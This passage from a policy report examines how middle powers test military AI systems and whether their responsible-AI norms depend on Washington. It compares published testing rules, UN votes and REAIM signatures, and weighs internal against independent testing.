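| United States | Yes for weapons; most decision support falls outside the directive | The services, overseen by a smaller test office | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt | Yes, by the deputy secretary or, for non-statutory rules, the Barrier Removal Board | The 2023 directive and 2026 strategy; weapon reviews are not public |

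The table compares published procedures, so it favours states that publish them. Britain looks careful partly because anyone can read JSP 936, but a British team may tailor its requirements to omit a test without telling anyone outside. Israel may test some systems thoroughly without disclosing it. An entry of "not public" therefore leaves open whether a state tests its systems, because a ministry has reason to keep quiet whether it has nothing to show or something to protect.

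The lack of reported refusals proves less than critics might think. Suppose a ministry rejects one system in ten, but only one rejection in 20 becomes public. Each system then has a 0.5% chance of producing a rejection that outsiders hear about. The chance that they hear of none among 20 systems is

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

For a ministry that never rejects anything, the chance is 100%. Silence would be almost as likely from a strict ministry as from a lax one. If half of all rejections became public, the figure for the strict ministry would fall to

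0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

and silence would start to look suspicious. A duty to publish refusals would therefore make even an empty list informative.

A low number of refusals could also mean that the rules work well. Teams may abandon weak projects before review, or fix the faults they expect a reviewer to find. Frequent refusals might reflect strict reviewers or bad engineering.

### Should builders and buyers test their own systems?

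The main arguments for internal testing are speed, secrecy and expertise, and expertise seems to us the strongest. If qualified people are as scarce as the British ministry reported, a new testing agency would have to recruit them from the teams that build and buy AI. The agency might then lack the practical knowledge to find faults, and the builders would have fewer people to fix them. Internal testers also know which data were hard to collect and which parts of the model worry the developers.

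In-house testers can work faster, which matters because software changes often. If a supplier updates the drone's software every month, an in-house tester can rerun old recordings the same day, while an outside agency may need a contract and new security clearances. Secrecy is another reason to use in-house testers, just as it is a reason to test at home rather than in a foreign laboratory.

The first reason for independent testing is that a team has an incentive to keep testing its own system until it passes. As in the earlier example of five states, a drone that fails in 5% of trials has about a 70% chance of passing 30 in a row at least once in five attempts. A team that makes a small, useless change after each failed attempt gives its drone those extra chances. An internal team may honestly believe that its last change fixed the problem, and report only the final result. If the drone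 passed on the fifth attempt, an independent tester who keeps every result would see the four failed attempts before it.

Independent testers with no deadline to meet can also press suppliers harder for information. The reviewers in Tokyo depend on what companies disclose, and a project office that needs a company's goodwill to finish on time may hesitate to ask for more.

But a separate organisation does not always judge independently. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ, another company, as independent adviser. In 2009 a review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found serious failings by both companies and by the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. The ministry then created the Military Aviation Authority,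 a regulator inside the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft.

That precedent resolves much of the objection about secrecy, since the regulator's staff can hold security clearances, but not the objection about expertise. A minister responsible for both the regulator and the buyers can also still put pressure on either. The AI Security Institute might be more independent because it belongs to a different department. But the British letter proposes only to explore new evaluation methods with it, and the institute would have limited influence if it could test the drone but not delay it.

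We think the best testing arrangement depends on the risk. Builders should do most of the testing, because they do it fastest. For systems that choose or suggest targets, a separate government team could hold a sealed set of recordings, run a sample of field trials and log every attempt. This would need far fewer people than repeating all the tests. JSP 936 already recommends independent ethics assurance for large or ethically risky projects. The ministry could make this assurance compulsory and extend it to test results without creating a new agency.

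### Evidence the public could check

A ministry could give much better evidence that its rules work without revealing any weapon's weaknesses. The most direct evidence would be a yearly count of the systems its officials assessed at each risk level, and how many they approved, restricted, delayed, refused or withdrew. Restrictions matter as much as refusals, because if officials limited a third of systems to the conditions covered by tests, that would be strong evidence that they use the test results. Britain should also count how often teams tailor requirements, since many unrecorded exceptions would leave a rule with little force.

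Staff numbers are easier to publish and harder to disguise. Suppose a ministry has 20 qualified testers and 100 AI systems. At 220 working days a year, each system gets

20 × 220 / 100 = 44 days

of a tester's time. If each system has four updates a year, each version gets 11. That may be plenty for a scheduling tool, but it would be very little for a drone that has to recognise tanks in snow, towns and smoke. Numbers like these cannot prove that testing is good, but they can show that the promised testing is impossible.

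Audit reports would be better evidence than a ministry's account of itself. British organisations already have to keep auditable evidence for their yearly statements, so the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, could sample projects and check whether the tests took place before approval. It could publish how many files were complete while keeping the files themselves secret. The ministry's new guidance may make such an audit easier. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a handbook from the Defence AI Centre covers a system from design to use and indicates what evidence the ministry expects from suppliers.

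Outsiders know little even about which systems an auditor would examine. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* lists British military AI programmes, including an army strike project and a targeting network. The campaign group believes nobody had published such a list before and complains that the ministry refused to give details.

Incident records are the hardest to produce and would reveal the most about results. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, criticises the British ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry cannot know whether the error rate in use matches the rate in its tests. A useful record would include near misses, the software version, and the number of flights or targets, because five errors in 50 flights is a much higher rate than five in 5,000.

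Outside investigators can supply some of this information for the worst cases. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. But investigators mostly learn about attacks that leave bodies or wreckage. They will rarely hear that the vehicle-spotting drone marked a bus as a tank and a soldier noticed in time, even though a tester would learn more from a hundred such reports than from one disaster.

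## Does the spread of safety norms depend on Washington?

Japan's technical checks draw on a Pentagon toolkit, and South Korea's testing researchers built their proposal around requirements they found in American documents. The United States has since changed course, creating a rough natural experiment that lets observers compare middle powers' votes and rules before and after the change. Those votes and rules should have loosened if middle powers were following Washington, but not if they hold the norms for their own reasons.

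Most of the seven middle powers compared below have not followed Washington so far. Only Israel moved into opposition at the UN when the United States did. There is much less evidence on testing, because few ministries have published new rules since January 2026.

### Two American changes, a few months apart

The United States changed its diplomatic position before its defence policy. In 2024 it voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, which passed by 159 votes to two, according to HCSS. On 6 November 2025 it voted against the follow-up, alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Hegseth's strategy followed in January 2026, and the order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 came in June.

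The UN votes of late 2025 came before Hegseth signed his strategy, so they can show whether states followed American diplomacy, but not how they reacted to the Pentagon's new attitude to testing. The A Coruña summit took place less than four weeks after the signing, which left states little time to respond. Only national rules written since then provide a direct test of the Pentagon's influence.

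### How seven states signed and voted

Three columns of the table come from official records. The A Coruña column is based on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list. The military AI column is based on the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which gives every state's vote. The autonomous weapons column is based on the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, a press release that names only the states that opposed or abstained.

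Italics mark answers based on news reports or other secondary accounts. For example, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the first states to endorse the Political Declaration.

| State | Political Declaration, 2023 | REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | UN vote on military AI, November 2025 | UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2025 |
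|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | *No* | *No* | *No* | No | For | For, or did not vote |
| South Korea | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | Yes | For, as a main sponsor | For, or did not vote |
| Israel | *Yes* | *No* | *No* | No | Against | Against |
| Turkey | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | For, as a co-sponsor | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes | For, as a co-sponsor | For, or did not vote |
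| Japan | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | Yes | For, as a co-sponsor | For, or did not vote |
| Britain | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | Yes | For, as a co-sponsor | For, or did not vote |
| United States, for comparison | *Yes* | *Yes* | *Yes* | No | Against | Against |

None of the seven dropped out of REAIM when Washington did. Five signed in 2026, and the other two, India and Israel, had not signed in 2024 either. Six voted for the military AI resolution that Washington opposed. They include South Korea, Japan, Britain and Turkey, all treaty allies with the most to lose from displeasing the United States. South Korea was open about its role, and its foreign ministry advertised "overwhelming support" for the text, according to Lee in *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*.

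Israel is the exception, because it joined the opponents in the same year as the United States. Only Russia and North Korea had voted against the 2024 resolution. But the committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs, and the two governments voted differently on at least nine of them. Of the paragraphs Washington opposed, Israel supported one and abstained on five. Israel had also stayed out of the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024, both of which Washington signed. It seems to have its own objections to such texts, which now overlap more with American ones.

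Turkey's abstention on autonomous weapons is weak evidence of American influence, because Turkey also abstained on the first such resolution in 2023, when the United States voted in favour. India voted against the 2023 resolution but neither opposed nor abstained on the one in December 2025. Britain did join the United States in voting against a third text, on AI in nuclear command systems, as did France and Russia. It passed by 118 votes to nine. Britain had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, so its vote was not necessarily a rejection of that norm.

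### Was the American vote about AI at all?

Other governments had reason to see the American vote as part of a wider quarrel with the UN. On the same day, 168 countries voted for a text on the Disarmament Commission's report, and only the United States voted against it. In explaining its vote on military AI, the US delegation objected to global governance but did not argue that armed forces should test less. That explanation gave allies that trusted the 2020 principles no reason to abandon them.

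The votes on individual paragraphs support this reading. Washington voted for one paragraph that, according to Russia, promoted formats outside the UN such as the REAIM summits. Even that support did not last, as Washington declined to sign the REAIM text three months later.

States that use the phrase "responsible AI", whether they copied it from Washington or arrived at it another way, now defend it without American help. In the debate recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia attacked the resolution as an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use, and Iran objected to the same idea as ambiguous and restrictive. One of the paragraphs that both governments criticised for this wording passed by 148 votes to two, with the United States abstaining.

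### The states outside the table

Washington's influence may be easier to see outside the seven states. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia all co-sponsored the UN resolution in November 2025, but none is on the A Coruña list. The first four border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad and depend heavily on American protection. These four fit a mechanism suggested by Horowitz and Kahn, in which a government unsure of its standing with Washington finds it hard to sign statements that a great power might oppose.

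The pattern has exceptions, though. Finland has the longest border with Russia of any NATO member, and Ukraine depends on American intelligence and weapons, yet both signed. Brazil, which does not rely on American troops, co-sponsored the UN resolution but is also missing from the A Coruña list. States near Russia may also have disliked the more concrete commitments in the A Coruña text, whatever Washington thought of them. Separating these explanations would require knowing why each government stayed away, and none of the five is publicly known to have explained its decision.

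Comparing meetings led by Washington with meetings led by other governments gives clearer evidence. The State Department hosted the first meeting of the Political Declaration's endorsers in March 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the endorsers planned three working groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain as chairs. The work stopped after the change of US administration, and the other four chairs are not publicly known to have revived it. REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea organised, held its next summit on schedule, although the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

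The two efforts had overlapping members and similar aims, so the main difference was who organised them. States can maintain a norm without Washington if somebody else books the rooms, drafts the text and pays the staff. When Washington did that work itself, its partners did not take it over.

### What the pattern means for the four views

The votes of South Korea, Japan and Britain are strong evidence against the view that allies keep adjusting to current American policy. They fit well with the view that middle powers once borrowed American ideas and then made them their own. A borrowed rule can become an ordinary domestic rule, with officials whose jobs depend on it. Britain's responsible AI officers, for example, must still submit their yearly statements regardless of what Hegseth writes.

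India behaved as expected of a state that writes its own rules. It signed nothing that others had drafted, before or after the American change, and it voted for a UN process in which it has an equal voice. It also abstained on a paragraph about human rights law. India's position depends so little on Washington that the American change hardly tests it.

The votes provide almost no evidence on whether combat use and arms sales lower testing standards. A state can vote for responsible AI at the UN while its military accepts an AI weapon after 30 trials instead of 300. Turkey signed the A Coruña text without any publicly known rule on testing AI weapons, and Israel endorsed the Political Declaration but has published no test standard. Both facts are compatible with decoupling between commitments and practice, and neither has much to do with the United States.

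The evidence best supports the view that middle powers can uphold the norms without Washington, at least in diplomacy. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin found in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts on the subject broadened and deepened during 2025, the year American support fell away. The talks that Washington had voted against also took place as planned, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 156 committee votes in November 2025 for a resolution on autonomous weapons that Austria had tabled. The campaign's later figure of 163 supporters probably refers to the 2026 committee vote. If so, support grew by seven states after the Pentagon's new strategy.

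But a vote or signature commits no money and sets no pass mark for trials. Supporting a text that a powerful ally opposes is still some evidence of commitment, because the supporter risks at least some irritation in Washington, but it is not evidence that anyone ran another trial.

### Have national rules loosened since January 2026?

None of the seven governments is publicly known to have cited the American change as a reason for loosening its own rules. The British letter of June 2026 comes closest, but its stated reason for faster adoption was what adversaries were doing, and the ministry has not publicly withdrawn JSP 936. South Korea's call for faster procurement was in draft before Hegseth's strategy appeared. Japan has not published a looser version of its 2025 guideline. India's new policy embraces autonomous weapons, but that follows from positions India has taken at the UN for years.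 Turkey and Israel have no public test rule for military AI to loosen.

AI suppliers' policies do not clearly follow Washington's either. In February 2025, eleven months before Hegseth's strategy, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, citing global competition. Anthropic refused to loosen its terms when the Pentagon asked.

This silence is weaker evidence than it may seem, because ministries revise their rules slowly. Suppose Britain and Japan both secretly intended to follow Washington, but each revises its rules only once every four years, at a time unrelated to American events. About 11 months passed between Hegseth's strategy and early December 2026. The chance that neither revision fell in that period is

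(1 − 11/48)² ≈ 0.59.

So even if both ministries were followers, outsiders would more likely than not have seen nothing yet. With a two-year cycle the chance falls to

(1 − 11/24)² ≈ 0.29,

and silence would begin to count as evidence against following. Britain's review of JSP 936 is now due, which makes the next version the best single test available. If it dropped the requirement that tests cover the conditions of use, and cited the need to work with American forces, that would be strong evidence of dependence.

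A loosened rule would not by itself prove American influence. The war with Iran, the fighting in Ukraine and the clash between India and Pakistan in May 2025 all gave armed forces reasons to want drones sooner, which would push ministries in the same direction as Hegseth's strategy. One way to separate the causes is to compare close American allies with states that have looser ties. If Japan and Britain cut their test requirements while India and Pakistan did not, despite their tense border, Washington's influence would be the more likely explanation. War and rivalry would be more likely if all four cut them.

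### NATO, civilian standards and the Red Cross

Middle powers can also get their norms from sources other than Washington. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, are the closest to the old American ones. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Five closely resemble those on the Pentagon's 2020 list. NATO's reliability principle also ties testing to defined uses across a system's life, and adds that this may include NATO or national certification.

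NATO decides by consensus, so the United States, which helped to write these principles, cannot repeal them alone. The alliance may therefore preserve an American norm that the Pentagon has stopped emphasising, but Washington can also block anything stricter. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO promised an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluation, but no pass marks for recognition models are publicly known. The principles apply to Britain and Turkey as members, less strongly to Japan and South Korea as partners, and not at all to India or Pakistan.

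Civilian technical standards reach further, and South Korea and India already draw on them for testing. National standards bodies vote on ISO standards, so a new US defence secretary cannot rewrite them. American civilian guidance is less protected. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the standards institute NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, but left the parts on reliability and safety alone.

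Civilian standards are limited because they were not written about attacks. An ISO document can help testers decide how to measure the effect of fog on the vehicle-spotting drone, but it cannot help a commander decide whether wrongly marking 2% of civilian vehicles is acceptable in a town. A state that relied only on civilian texts could end up with something like India's ETAI framework, which has good headings on software quality but does not cover who may stop the weapon.

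The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, addresses that gap. Since 2021 it has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others it wants limits on targets, area, duration and the number of attacks, along with effective human supervision. The ban on unpredictable weapons would in effect require testing. If the drone chose its own targets and had never flown in a city, its users could not predict what it would do there, so the ICRC's rule would bar them from sending it.

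This combination of bans and limits has spread without American sponsorship. The UN Secretary-General adopted a similar "two-tier approach", and the Austrian resolution of November 2025 took note of it. In 2023, the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

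The UN negotiations on autonomous weapons missed the deadline and ended in November with a promise of further talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Red Cross and a large majority of states could put a treaty on the agenda without Washington, but they could not get one adopted over its opposition because the talks require consensus.
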